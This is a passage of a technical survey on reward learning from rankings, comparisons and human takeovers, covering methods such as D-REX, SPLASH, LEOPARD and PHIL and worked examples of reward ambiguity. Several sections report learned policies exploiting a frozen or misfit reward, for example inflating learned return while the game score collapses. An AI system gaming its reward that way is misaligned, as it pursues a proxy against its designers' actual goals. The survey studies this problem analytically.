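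Their method, S3RR, trains several AIRL policies under increasingly poor conditions and treats each as one level of degradation. They tried giving AIRL fewer demonstrations (ten, six, three or one), shrinking its networks (from five layers to one), and increasing the penalty on large network weights. The rest of the method follows SSRR. Each level needs its own training run, so the computation required grows with the number of levels.

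| Method | HalfCheetah correlation | HalfCheetah score | Ant correlation | Ant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best demonstration | – | 1,246 | – | 1,559 |
| S3RR, fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| S3RR, smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| S3RR, weight penalty | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| SSRR | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |

The weight penalty produced a HalfCheetah policy that scored more than six times as much as the best demonstration. On Ant, all three versions reached only about 61% of the best demonstration's score. The SSRR scores come from the 2020 experiments, which used different demonstrations, so the comparison between the two methods is only rough.

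S3RR also had the problem it was meant to solve. Chen and colleagues found that AIRL policies trained with weight penalties of 1 and 100 performed well, while the one trained with a penalty of 10 behaved randomly. Since a larger penalty did not always make the policy worse, ranking by penalty gave the wrong order. They conclude that probably no single way of degrading behavior suits every task. The user therefore has to find one that suits the task, which is hard to check without the true reward.

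### Long games against an opponent

*SPLASH!* finds other weaknesses in D-REX when a task is long and has an opponent. D-REX keeps T-REX's rule that the better snippet in a pair never starts earlier than the worse one, which suits games where the player steadily progresses but not those where a team can fall behind. If two noisy runs both end in defeat, D-REX may label the end of the narrower defeat as better than the opening of the heavier one, even though the score was still level then. Paired snippets may also show different parts of the game, such as defending and attacking, which are hard to compare.

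The SPLASH method compares whole games, sampled at wide intervals to save computation. It adds a penalty that pushes the reward to be higher at the end of a won game than at the start, and lower at the end of a lost game. It also drops any pair in which the supposedly better run had a lower score or a worse result.

The test was capture the flag between teams of two boats. A person played 50 games against a simple program and won 47, choosing high-level commands such as "attack" and "guard" instead of steering directly. A clone of these choices won 99 of 100 games against the same program, while a clone of the steering won only 2. D-REX's assumption that the clone is much better than random would have been doubtful for the second clone, so the test relied heavily on the high-level commands.

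*SPLASH!* compares its learned reward with D-REX's on games with less noise than those used for training. SPLASH's predicted returns stayed closer to the true ones, and its reward rose when the clone's team captured a flag and fell when the opponents captured one. D-REX's reward was too erratic to show this clearly.

The experiments stop there, without training a policy on the learned reward. The real boats on the Charles River in Boston ran the clone, which won one game, lost one and tied one. SPLASH also needs the game's score to filter its pairs, which is the true measure of success in this task. Its ranking is therefore closer to one made by adding noise and then corrected by a judge than to one made without a judge.

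### When the demonstrator's flaws look like skill

Pan and colleagues write that the basic assumption, that performance falls steadily with noise, "may not hold in more complex domains". They don't test this, and they don't compare LEOS-IL with D-REX. The Atari clones that needed some noise to get unstuck show that the assumption can fail at low noise levels, though the measured curves fall over the whole range.

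A different problem could arise even where the assumption holds. Suppose the mug operator pauses over the mug in every attempt, and so does the clone. Random commands push the hand away from the mug, so in noisier runs the mug lands in the box less often and the hand also pauses less. The ranking correctly places these runs lower, but the learned reward may favor pausing as well as success, because both are more common in the better runs. The final policy could then keep the pause or even lengthen it. A person's ranking by speed would count against the pause. None of these experiments tests for such a habit directly.

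The main difference between ranking by noise and ranking by judgment is that a person can compare two ways of doing the task and prefer the one the demonstrator rarely uses. Adding noise only degrades the demonstrator's behavior, so the resulting rankings only cover behavior that is worse than the demonstrator's. D-REX infers what would be better by assuming that whatever noise destroys is good and that more of it would be better. This works on HalfCheetah, where noise slows the robot and the task rewards speed. D-REX can't identify a mistake that the demonstrator makes every time.

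## The view that comparisons must keep pace with the learner

Suppose a reward fitted to ranked recordings of slow mug placements favors speed, and the policy that optimizes it starts throwing the mug at the box. No operator threw the mug, so nobody ranked a throw against a careful placement. The learned reward scores a throw by the features it shares with the faster recordings. People could correct this with a few new comparisons, but only after the throwing starts.

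On this view, ranked demonstrations are only a starting point, because a learner that improves will behave in ways that nobody has judged. Christiano and colleagues therefore had people judge the learner's own attempts throughout training.

### Practice, ask, refit, repeat

Their method trains a policy and a learned reward together, and it needs no demonstrations. People first compare clips of an untrained policy. The method then repeats four steps:

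1. The policy practices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the learned reward.
2. A program cuts short clips from this practice and selects pairs of them.
3. A person says which clip in each pair is better.
4. The program refits the reward to all the comparisons so far, using the Bradley-Terry penalty, and the policy continues with the new reward.

The steps run in parallel, so the policy keeps practicing while the person decides. To save the person's time, the program trains three reward networks on different samples of the comparisons and shows the pairs whose predictions differ most across the networks. Choosing pairs this way did worse than random selection on some tasks. The program also asks less often as training goes on, with about half as many questions per step once the policy has practiced twice as long. The early answers give the policy a usable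 reward, and later answers correct that reward as the policy's behavior changes.

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) goes further and argues that the pairs being compared should stay close to what the current policy does. For example, comparing two clumsy grasps helps little once the policy has stopped grasping that way.

People judged less than 1% of the learner's experience. On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as reinforcement learning on the true reward. Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. On Enduro, human judges favored any progress toward passing other cars, and the resulting policy outperformed one that the same kind of algorithm trained using the game's score as the reward. On Q\*bert, the policy trained on human judgments never got past the first level.

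### A backflip nobody demonstrated

The clearest case of people judging a behavior without demonstrating it is a backflip by the simulated Hopper robot. It would be hard to steer the robot's joints through a flip by hand or to write a formula that rewards one. Christiano and colleagues trained the robot to flip, land upright and flip again with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. They also trained the HalfCheetah robot to move forward on one leg with 800 comparisons, and an Enduro player to stay level with the other cars with about 1,300.

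The learner had no demonstrator to outperform here, so the result shows that judgments alone can convey a goal, but not that they enable a learner to outperform a demonstrator. The researchers were also the judges.

The method also depends on the policy producing attempts that differ in quality. If every early attempt is equally bad, the judge has no basis for preferring one over another. This happens in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do many things right before scoring at all.

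### Adding demonstrations

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) dealt with this by starting the learner from demonstrations. An expert game tester recorded a few episodes of each of nine games. The learner first trained to imitate these recordings, and the first 500 comparisons covered clips of its play. Another 6,300 comparisons followed over 500 rounds of practice. In some runs, a program also paired early clips of the learner with clips of the expert and labeled the expert's as better, which added 1,000 comparisons without a judge.

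In most runs, the judge was a program that compared clips by their true reward. Comparisons by human contractors led to similar results in most games and clearly worse ones in three.

Without demonstrations, the learner made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Ibarz and colleagues report that the learner with demonstrations beat pure imitation in seven games in one passage and in eight in another. Beating the expert was much harder. The table shows scores for the version with all 6,800 comparisons and the automatic labels.

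| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 19,844 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 79 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 803 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 99,320 | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 34,900 | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 0 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 74,456 | 52,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 99,450 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 101,120 | 500 |

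Ibarz and colleagues count Pong and Enduro as the games where the learner beat the demonstrator. The learner's Breakout score was also above the best demonstration, though results varied a lot between runs. The expert was weak at all three games and lost at Pong on average. Where the expert was strong, the learner fell far short, scoring less than 1% of the expert's average on Seaquest.

Demonstrations can also hold a learner back once it outperforms them. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, the algorithm kept pushing the policy toward the expert's recorded actions throughout training, and on Enduro the learner did better without any demonstrations. When the researchers gradually removed this push, the Enduro score rose, but the score on Montezuma's Revenge fell.

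### What happens when the comparisons stop

Christiano and colleagues tested whether fresh comparisons were needed by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. The resulting policies did poorly. On Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

Ibarz and colleagues tested a fixed reward under more favorable conditions. They took the reward network from the end of their most successful run, which had been trained on comparisons of both early and skilled play, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. This did not do significantly better than the original procedure in any game. It did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because the policy found ways to keep raising its learned return that made its game score collapse.

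Policies sometimes exploited the reward during ordinary training too, but only temporarily. Once a policy used an exploit often, it appeared in the clips, the judge marked it as worse, and refitting the reward removed the incentive. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward.

T-REX also uses a frozen reward. It scored zero only on Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, and it did well on most other games. Together, these results suggest that a frozen reward is riskiest in games that demand a lot of exploration and is often good enough elsewhere.

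### The price in human time

Ibarz and colleagues assume a rate of 750 comparisons an hour, at which 6,800 comparisons would take about nine hours. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

Judging clips is a bigger burden than the hours of labeling suggest, because someone must stay available throughout training. In the experiments with human judges, contractors labeled new clips about every six hours, or every twelve rounds. At that pace, 500 rounds take more than ten days, and someone must keep coming back. Brown and colleagues object in the T-REX paper that the method requires "constant human supervision." A person can instead rank twelve recordings in one sitting and leave, but then nobody is watching if the policy later starts throwing the mug.

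Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most robotics research on learning from comparisons uses the true reward as the judge because human judges are too expensive. Such experiments show what perfectly informed comparisons could achieve, which may be more than human comparisons would.

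### One reward from several kinds of feedback

Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations mainly to train the policy and comparisons to train the reward. In *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue that training in separate stages wastes data, because a reward fitted only to comparisons ignores what the demonstrations show about people's goals.

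*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which fits one reward to all the demonstrations and comparisons at once. (This is Jason Brown, not the Daniel Brown of T-REX.) LEOPARD ranks every good demonstration above everything the learner has done, and every deliberately bad demonstration below all of that. A person can also rank the demonstrations within each group and compare clips of the learner's behavior.

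To fit the reward, LEOPARD treats each attempt τ in the ordering as the winner of a contest against all the attempts below it:

P(τ wins) = e^(βR(τ)) / (e^(βR(τ)) + Σ e^(βR(τ′))), summed over the attempts τ′ ranked below τ,

where β says how reliable the feedback is. With β = 1 and a single attempt below, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If a mug demonstration has a learned return of 3 and two of the learner's attempts have 1 each, the demonstration wins with probability 20.09 / (20.09 + 2.72 + 2.72), or about 0.79. Training raises such probabilities. LEOPARD then trains the policy, adds its new attempts to the ordering and refits the reward, for eight rounds in all. Even if nobody answers another question, the reward therefore keeps training on the learner's latest behavior.

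The table gives average final scores over 16 runs, with some extreme runs removed for Cliff Walking. Every mixture uses the same total amount of feedback, so adding one kind means using less of another. The last row shows results for the usual procedure of fitting a reward to demonstrations and then adjusting it with comparisons, using the best setting for each task.

| Feedback | HalfCheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
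|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Good demonstrations and comparisons | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |
| Usual two-stage procedure | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |

Given the same kinds of feedback, LEOPARD did much better than the two-stage procedure on every task. No single mixture of feedback was best on all the tasks. Replacing some good demonstrations with bad ones helped on Cliff Walking, where a bad demonstration shows an agent walking off the cliff, but hurt on the other three tasks.

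These experiments provide little evidence about whether LEOPARD can beat a demonstrator. Brown, Ek and Mullins took the good demonstrations from the best of several programs they had trained on the true reward, but they compare LEOPARD with other methods, not with those programs. LEOPARD's ordering could even make it harder to beat a demonstrator, because it ranks the learner's attempt below every good demonstration even if the learner places the mug faster than any operator did. Comparisons among the learner's own attempts could counteract this, but the experiments don't test which effect would be stronger. The automatic labels used by Ibarz and colleagues carried a milder form of this risk, and they lowered the score on Breakout, where the demonstrations were poor.

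### Takeovers as comparisons

When a person supervising a robot takes over the controls, they are comparing the action the robot was about to take with their own. Recording both actions provides a comparison label without a separate judging session. DAgger and its descendants use only the person's action, as an example to imitate.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) applies this idea to simulated driving. The system, PPL, shows a human driver where the car is heading, and the driver takes over if the path looks dangerous. PPL records the driver's action as better than the car's, both in the current state and in the next four predicted states. It trains the policy directly on these comparisons, without a learned reward, and also trains it to copy the driver.

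After 10,000 steps, of which people controlled 2,900, the policy completed 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for the best competing method and 95% for the human driver. In tests with a program as the driver, copying alone reached 42%, comparisons alone 4%, and the two together 81%. Comparisons therefore added a lot to copying but could not replace it. Cai and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the policy can fall below the driver, but this guarantee, like those for cloning, does not show that the policy can outperform the driver.

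In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a real robot arm whose operator wears a headset that draws the robot's planned path in the room. When the operator takes over, the policy keeps planning, and their method, PHIL, pairs each rejected plan with the operator's movement over the same 1.5 seconds. They trained policies on identical corrections, either by copying them or by comparing them with the rejected plans. Comparisons raised the success rate from 40% to 68% at folding a towel and from 28% to 52% at putting a carrot in a pot. The rates were equal at picking up a banana and differed by one trial in 25 at putting a lemon in a drawer (36% and 40%).

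PHIL lost its advantage when the data mixed these early corrections with ones that operators made while watching the robot without the headset. Its success rates fell to between 0% and 20%, while copying the same mixture gave 60% on both the banana and the lemon, better than PHIL achieved on either task with any data. PHIL also collects its corrections from a fixed policy in a single round, so it has not yet tested the repeated loop.

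Takeovers are also noisy labels. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots, and the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. A label can also go out of date, because the policy may improve until its own action is better than the person's earlier correction.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, address this directly. For each stored correction, they estimate the value Q of the person's action and of the action the policy would take now. The comparison then gets a weight of

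σ(Q(person's action) − Q(policy's current action)),

where σ is the function that turns a difference in returns into a probability in the Bradley-Terry model. The weight is 0.5 when the two actions are equally good and falls below that when the policy's is better. On a real robot arm pressing a bell, this reached 100% success, compared with 76% for a constant weight of 0.5. At pushing a ball, it reached 70%, while the best competing method reached 46%. At moving a sandbag, the lead was only 68% to 66%.

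A classifier trained to recognize the finished task also gave the policy a reward of 1 for each success. When Mo and colleagues removed the reinforcement learning on that reward and left only the comparisons, the success rate on the bell task fell to 34%.

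## Does a ranking settle what the reward is?

T-REX and D-REX fit a reward once and then optimize it, which makes sense only if the ranking leaves little doubt about the reward. Christiano and colleagues keep collecting comparisons because they expect a lot of doubt to remain. How much doubt a ranking leaves, and how much a learner can tolerate, are partly mathematical questions.

### How accurate the reward has to be

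In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues assume that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, w · φ(s), and that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The features can be anything, including the outputs of a neural network's last hidden layer. The true reward equals the learned reward plus some error in each state, and a discount γ shrinks rewards at every step. They prove that the learner is sure to beat the average demonstration if

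V(best) − V(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2 max|error| / (1 − γ).

V is the true expected return, and "best" is the best possible policy, so the left side is the demonstrator's shortfall. On the right, max|error| is the largest reward error in any state, and ε_Φ is the largest gap on any one feature between the discounted feature totals of the best policy and those of the learner.

The proof splits a policy's true return into the return that the learned reward predicts and the discounted sum of the errors along the way. The predicted returns of the best policy and the learner differ by at most ε_Φ, because the weights add up to at most 1. In the worst case, the errors raise the best policy's true return and lower the learner's, each by at most max|error| × (1 + γ + γ² + …), or max|error| / (1 − γ). The learner therefore falls short of the best policy by at most the right side of the formula, and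 if the demonstrations fall short by more, the learner outperforms them.

With γ = 0.99, a worst-case reward error of 0.01 per step can lower the return by up to 2 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 2. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. For a demonstrator who could gain 10 points, the guarantee holds as long as ε_Φ is below 8. An error of 0.05 can lower the return by up to 10, so the guarantee no longer holds. The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is worse.

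The term ε_Φ drops out if reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the learned reward. That policy's predicted return is at least as high as any other's, so it can do worse than another policy only because of errors in the learned reward. Otherwise, keeping ε_Φ small would require the learner to behave like a best policy that nobody has seen.

The theorem requires the learned reward to be accurate in every state, including states that no demonstration reached. Suppose the learned reward is within 0.01 of the truth wherever the operators took the mug, but is off by 1 when the mug is in the air. The error term in the formula is then 200 points, more than the maximum of any 100-point task. The theorem no longer guarantees that the learner will do well, though it still might, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The formula also counts harmless differences as errors.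 A learned reward that is double the true one everywhere leads to the same policy, yet its error is as large as the true reward.

The condition doesn't mention rankings. They matter only if they make the learned reward accurate.

### Three ranked attempts

Suppose a robot's return depends on two features, progress and bumps, with true weights of 1 and −2. The learner receives attempts A, B and C, ranked from worst to best, but not the weights.

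| Attempt | Progress | Bumps | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| D (unseen) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| E (unseen) | 9 | 9 | −9 |
| F (unseen) | 6 | 5 | −4 |

Each comparison limits the weights. If one attempt beats another, the weights times the difference in their features must be positive. Doubling both weights doesn't change any ranking, so only their direction matters. With two features, the possible directions form a circle, and each comparison rules out half of it. Brown and colleagues call the size of the region left after all the comparisons the *reward ambiguity*.

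B differs from A by (2, 0), so the weight on progress must be positive. C differs from B by (1, −1), so the weight on progress must be greater than the weight on bumps. C differs from A by (3, −1), which is the sum of the other two differences, so this third comparison rules out no further weights. The weight directions consistent with the ranking run from −90° to 45°, measured from the progress axis, which is 135° out of 360°. The true direction, at −63°, is among them.

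D differs from C by (3, −1), just as C differs from A. Every weight vector that fits the ranking therefore correctly places D above C, so the ranking extrapolates to an attempt better than any in the data.

E is a reckless run that makes the most progress and hits nine things. It differs from C by (4, 8), so a weight vector ranks E above C whenever the penalty for a bump is less than half the reward for a unit of progress. This holds for directions from −27° to 45°, which is 72° of the surviving 135°. Ranking the three attempts ruled out almost two-thirds of all directions, but the share that wrongly ranks E above C rose slightly, from 50% to about 53%.

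Adding the comparison C over F narrows the possible rewards further. F makes one more unit of progress than C but has four more bumps, so the penalty for a bump must be more than a quarter of the reward for a unit of progress. The remaining directions span 76°, and E still ranks above C in only 12.5° of that, or about 16%. E ranks above D in none of them, compared with 38% before, so a learner that could finish like D or like E would now always choose D.

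Only one comparison gave information about the exchange rate between progress and bumps, because in that one the attempt with more progress also had more bumps. Among A, B and C, the attempt with more progress never has more bumps, and more data of the same kind would not help. For example, an attempt with 3 units of progress and 2 bumps would fall between A and B in the ranking and add three more comparisons, all of which the first two already imply. In general, the comparisons between neighbors in a ranking imply all the others. T-REX's twelve ranked games give 66 comparisons of whole games, but at most 11 separate constraints on the reward. The snippets that T-REX takes from each game add further contrasts, but some of their labels are wrong.

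The program that fits the reward still has to settle on one direction. If it trains for long enough with the Bradley-Terry penalty on A, B and C, it ends up near (1, −1), which correctly ranks E below C. If the designer had counted bumps in tens, so that C had 0.1 bumps instead of 1, the same program would end up with a reward that hardly penalizes bumps and ranks E above every other attempt. The ranking of A, B and C is the same in both cases, so whether the robot drives recklessly depends on the choice of units.

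### How many comparisons it takes

Brown and colleagues also estimate how quickly comparisons reduce the ambiguity. If every comparison halves what is left, then removing x% of the wrong weights takes

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

comparisons. That is one comparison for 50%, about 3.3 for 90% and 6.6, so in practice seven, for 99%. The number of features does not appear in the formula.

They state this for random cuts, where it is too optimistic. The proof assumes that each cut is equally likely to remove any wrong weight vector that remains. But a random cut removes a vector with probability proportional to its angle from the true one, so a vector 9° away has only a 5% chance of removal. The remaining vectors are therefore increasingly hard to remove. With two features, k random cuts leave 1/(k + 1) of the circle on average. Seven cuts leave 12.5%, where the formula gives 0.8%, and getting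 down to 1% takes 99 cuts. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the vectors that remain are mostly close to the true one.

Learning weights from error-free comparisons is a case of an older problem, finding the flat boundary that separates two kinds of points. According to *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012), the number of random examples required grows in proportion to the number of features divided by the error allowed. A learner that chooses its examples can need exponentially fewer. Jamieson and Nowak found a similar gap in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) for ranking n objects that can be described by d coordinates. Slightly more than d log n well-chosen comparisons are enough on average, but a learner that picks pairs at random has to compare almost all of the pairs. The D-REX formula therefore describes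 a learner that chooses its comparisons well.

Real comparisons are not random cuts either. Brown and colleagues call random cuts infeasible in practice and offer D-REX's noisy runs as a substitute. But those runs all come from one clone at different noise levels, so their differences tend to point the same way. If noise reduces progress and adds bumps, the higher-ranked run in every pair has more progress and fewer bumps. Any reward that rises with progress and falls with bumps fits these pairs, however it weighs one against the other. D-REX can produce 4,000 such pairs for an Atari game without settling the question that C and F settled.

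A learner that can ask questions could look for the missing contrast. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) calls a pair contested if some of the rewards that fit the data prefer one attempt and some prefer the other. If they all prefer the same attempt, the learner gains nothing from asking, however much better that attempt is. In the robot example, C against D is uninformative, while C against F is contested. The method searches for the pair with the widest disagreement, and it doesn't need recordings of either attempt. It generates feature totals within plausible ranges and asks which outcome is better, such as few critical cases under a long lockdown or more cases under a looser one. Some of these outcomes may be physically impossible. With labels computed from the true reward, the method needed no more labels than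 one that compared real trajectories.

People also leave out contrasts when they teach. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee, carefully avoiding a laptop but giving little attention to how close the cup gets to a person. The usual approach starts from whatever reward the demonstrations suggest, so the robot uses its first questions to undo mistakes about the neglected feature. Their robot keeps its belief about the laptop, assumes nothing about the distance to the person, and asks about pairs that differ in that distance. It also tells the teacher what to look at. In simulations with few questions, starting from this corrected belief did up to 30.8% better than the usual approach. In a user study, the corrected belief and these explanations each improved the learned reward.

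### Rankings against expert demonstrations

A ranking can contain information that even perfect demonstrations lack. The D-REX paper gives an example with one decision and three outcomes. Suppose the robot can put the mug in the box, leave it on the table or drop it on the floor. An expert always uses the box. A reward of 1 for the box and 0 for anything else fully explains the expert's behavior, but it treats the table and the floor as equally bad. If something later blocks the box, this reward gives the robot no reason to choose the table over the floor, but a ranking of all three outcomes would.

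Brown and colleagues generalize this by proving that a complete ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity about the reward than knowing the best policy does. Knowing the best policy means knowing that it beats each of the others. A complete ranking contains all those comparisons plus the ones among the other policies, and the extra comparisons cannot enlarge the set of possible rewards.

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result: all possible judgments between pairs of trajectories leave a strictly smaller region of possible rewards than all possible optimal demonstrations do. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, a judge who never errs, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. It also assumes that at least one ordering of flawed trajectories doesn't already follow from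 the demonstrations. This last assumption is mild, but it is nearly the same as the conclusion.

None of this shows that a few ranked failures are more useful than an expert's demonstrations. We can treat the six attempts in the robot example as everything the robot can do.

| What the learner knows | Directions that fit | Share of these that rank E above C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 360° | 50% |
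| A, B and C in order | 135° | 53% |
| A, B and C in order, and C over F | 76° | 16% |
| D is the best of the six | 102° | 20% |
| All six in order | 37° | 0% |

Knowing that D is best narrows down the reward more than the ranking of A, B and C does, but less than the ranking of all six. Larian and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid world. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest region of possible rewards, because an optimal demonstration is known to be at least as good as every alternative, while a comparison involves only one alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left a smaller region than demonstrations.

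The advantage of demonstrations on a small budget depends on the demonstrator being optimal. If the learner assumed that C was the best the robot could do, it would conclude that C beats D and rule out the true weights. A ranking of flawed attempts is incomplete, but it doesn't lead the learner to a false reward in this way.

Larian and colleagues also learned rewards from randomly chosen feedback in grid worlds with lava, where a program generated the feedback from the true reward. Comparisons did worse there than emergency stops, which halt the robot partway through an attempt. The simulated stops mostly came just before the robot entered the lava, the most important feature, while two random trajectories seldom differed in whether they touched it. When the program used the true reward to pick informative comparisons and grid worlds, the learned policies lost almost no reward on new layouts.

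Kim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without rankings. Their method uses a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. One of their guarantees holds even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, as long as each seriously misleading reward is ruled out by at least one demonstrator's limit. They also show that a new demonstrator is sure to help if their limit is tight enough and they spend enough time on actions that nobody else tried.

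### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Some ambiguity about the reward remains even with infinite data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward *partially identifiable* when several reward functions would produce exactly the same data. They work out which changes to a reward leave each kind of data unchanged, and which of these changes matter for a given use. A change that never alters the best policy is harmless if the learner only needs a policy. For example, a reward might include a bonus when the robot grasps the mug and subtract it, adjusted for discounting, when the robot lets go. This doesn't affect comparisons of whole attempts or which policy is best. Adding a fixed amount to every attempt's return doesn't affect them either, as *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision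 Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out.

Skalse and colleagues find that a judge who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than one who doesn't. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between two attempts can be calculated from the judge's error rate. For example, a judge who picks the faster mug attempt 88% of the time reveals that its reward is 2 points higher, while one who always picks it reveals only that its reward is higher. If people could compare every possible fragment of behavior repeatedly, their answers would determine the reward for everything that can happen in the task, provided that they make errors exactly as the model describes.

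Perfect comparisons give only an order, which isn't always enough to tell which action is better when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose careful placement always earns 1 point, and throwing the mug earns 3 points half the time and nothing otherwise. Throwing averages 1.5 points, so it is better. A reward that gives 1.2 for a successful throw ranks the three outcomes the same way, but throwing then averages 0.6 and placing is better. The main T-REX experiments ranked attempts by their exact scores, so those rankings contained only an order.

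Comparisons also can't determine the value of something that never happens in the training environment. If the robot practices in an empty room, it never bumps into anything, so even a complete ranking of its attempts gives no information about the value of bumps. The learned reward may work perfectly there and fail in a cluttered room. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that if a second environment allows a contrast between features that the first can't produce, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first but conflicts with feedback from the second.

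All these results assume that the judge can put any two attempts in order. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that a reasonable person may be unable to, for example when one attempt is faster and the other safer. Common practice discards such pairs. In the robot example, this could remove the pairs that determine the exchange rate between progress and bumps, because a judge is most likely to decline to compare two attempts when one makes more progress and the other has fewer bumps. Drago and colleagues treat "can't compare" as an answer and learn a separate reward for each objective. The learner then has a range of policies that trade the objectives off differently, and comparisons alone don't single out one of them as the best.

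### Acting on an unsettled reward

Most reward-learning methods pick one reward that fits the data and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how large the resulting error can be. Their example has a road with three lanes, on which a person values hitting balls, squares and triangles at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task is to estimate how much that person prefers a car that always steers right to one that always steers left. The true answer is 0.39. With six pieces of feedback (one demonstration and five comparisons), the rewards that fit give answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback doesn't determine which car the person prefers. Picking an arbitrary one of these rewards could give an estimate that is off by as much as 1.64. Lazzati and Metelli choose the midpoint, 0.20, which can't be off by more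 than 0.82.

The same caution helps when a learner is meant to outperform its demonstrator. With only A, B and C ranked, D beats C under every reward that fits the ranking, while E loses to C under 47% of them. A learner that maximizes its worst-case lead over C would therefore choose D before anyone had judged F. Syed and Schapire's learner also maximizes its worst-case lead over the demonstrator, but it uses the designer's knowledge of which features are good instead of a ranking.

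Caution can also make the learner reject a better attempt. Suppose the robot could make 20 units of progress with 3 bumps, for a true return of 14. Some of the fitting rewards depend almost entirely on bumps, and this attempt scores below C under them. The cautious learner would reject it and settle for D's 8 points until some comparison showed that a few bumps are acceptable for that much progress.

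## Does a learned reward hold up on better behavior than it was trained on?

Several rewards can fit the same ranking of weak attempts, and training picks one of them. T-REX works only if that reward still gives sensible scores to behavior better than anything in the ranking. Some researchers test this by scoring recordings of better behavior with the learned reward and comparing the scores with the true returns. Others train a policy to maximize the learned reward and look at how it behaves. Learned rewards have mostly done well on the first test but often badly on the second.

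### Predicted returns against true returns

For T-REX, Brown and colleagues drew extrapolation plots of the ranked demonstrations and other trajectories that the reward network wasn't trained on, including some far better than the best demonstration. Each point is a trajectory, with its true return on the horizontal axis and the return predicted by the learned reward on the vertical axis. The predicted returns are rescaled to the range of the true returns because a ranking doesn't fix the reward's scale. If the reward extrapolates, the points keep rising to the right of the best demonstration.

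The predictions were accurate for HalfCheetah and Hopper, even when the network was trained on only the worst demonstrations, and less clearly so for Ant. Among the eight Atari games, they were accurate for Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, but weak for Pong, Q\*bert and Hero. On Pong, the network gave higher rewards to long games in which neither player pulled ahead. On Q\*bert, the policy still scored forty times as much as the best demonstration, using the trick described earlier.

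The unseen trajectories presumably came, like the demonstrations, from an agent that improved by training on the game's true reward. A policy trained on the learned reward will instead do whatever that reward scores highest, including things that no agent trained on the true reward would do.

A plot of predicted against true returns can look good even when the learned reward is wrong, as the robot with progress and bumps shows. Suppose the network learns a reward of 1 for each unit of progress and −0.1 for each bump, when the true penalty for a bump is 2. Attempts A, B, C and D have true returns of −2, 0, 3 and 8 and predicted returns of 1.8, 3.8, 4.9 and 8.0, a correlation of 0.99. But the reckless attempt E has a true return of −9 and a predicted return of 8.1, so a learner that optimizes this reward would choose E.

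The newer plots in *SPLASH!* have a similar limitation, because their unseen games come from the same clone as the training games.

### Accurate rewards, bad policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) ran the second kind of check on three simulated tasks: moving a jointed arm's tip to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

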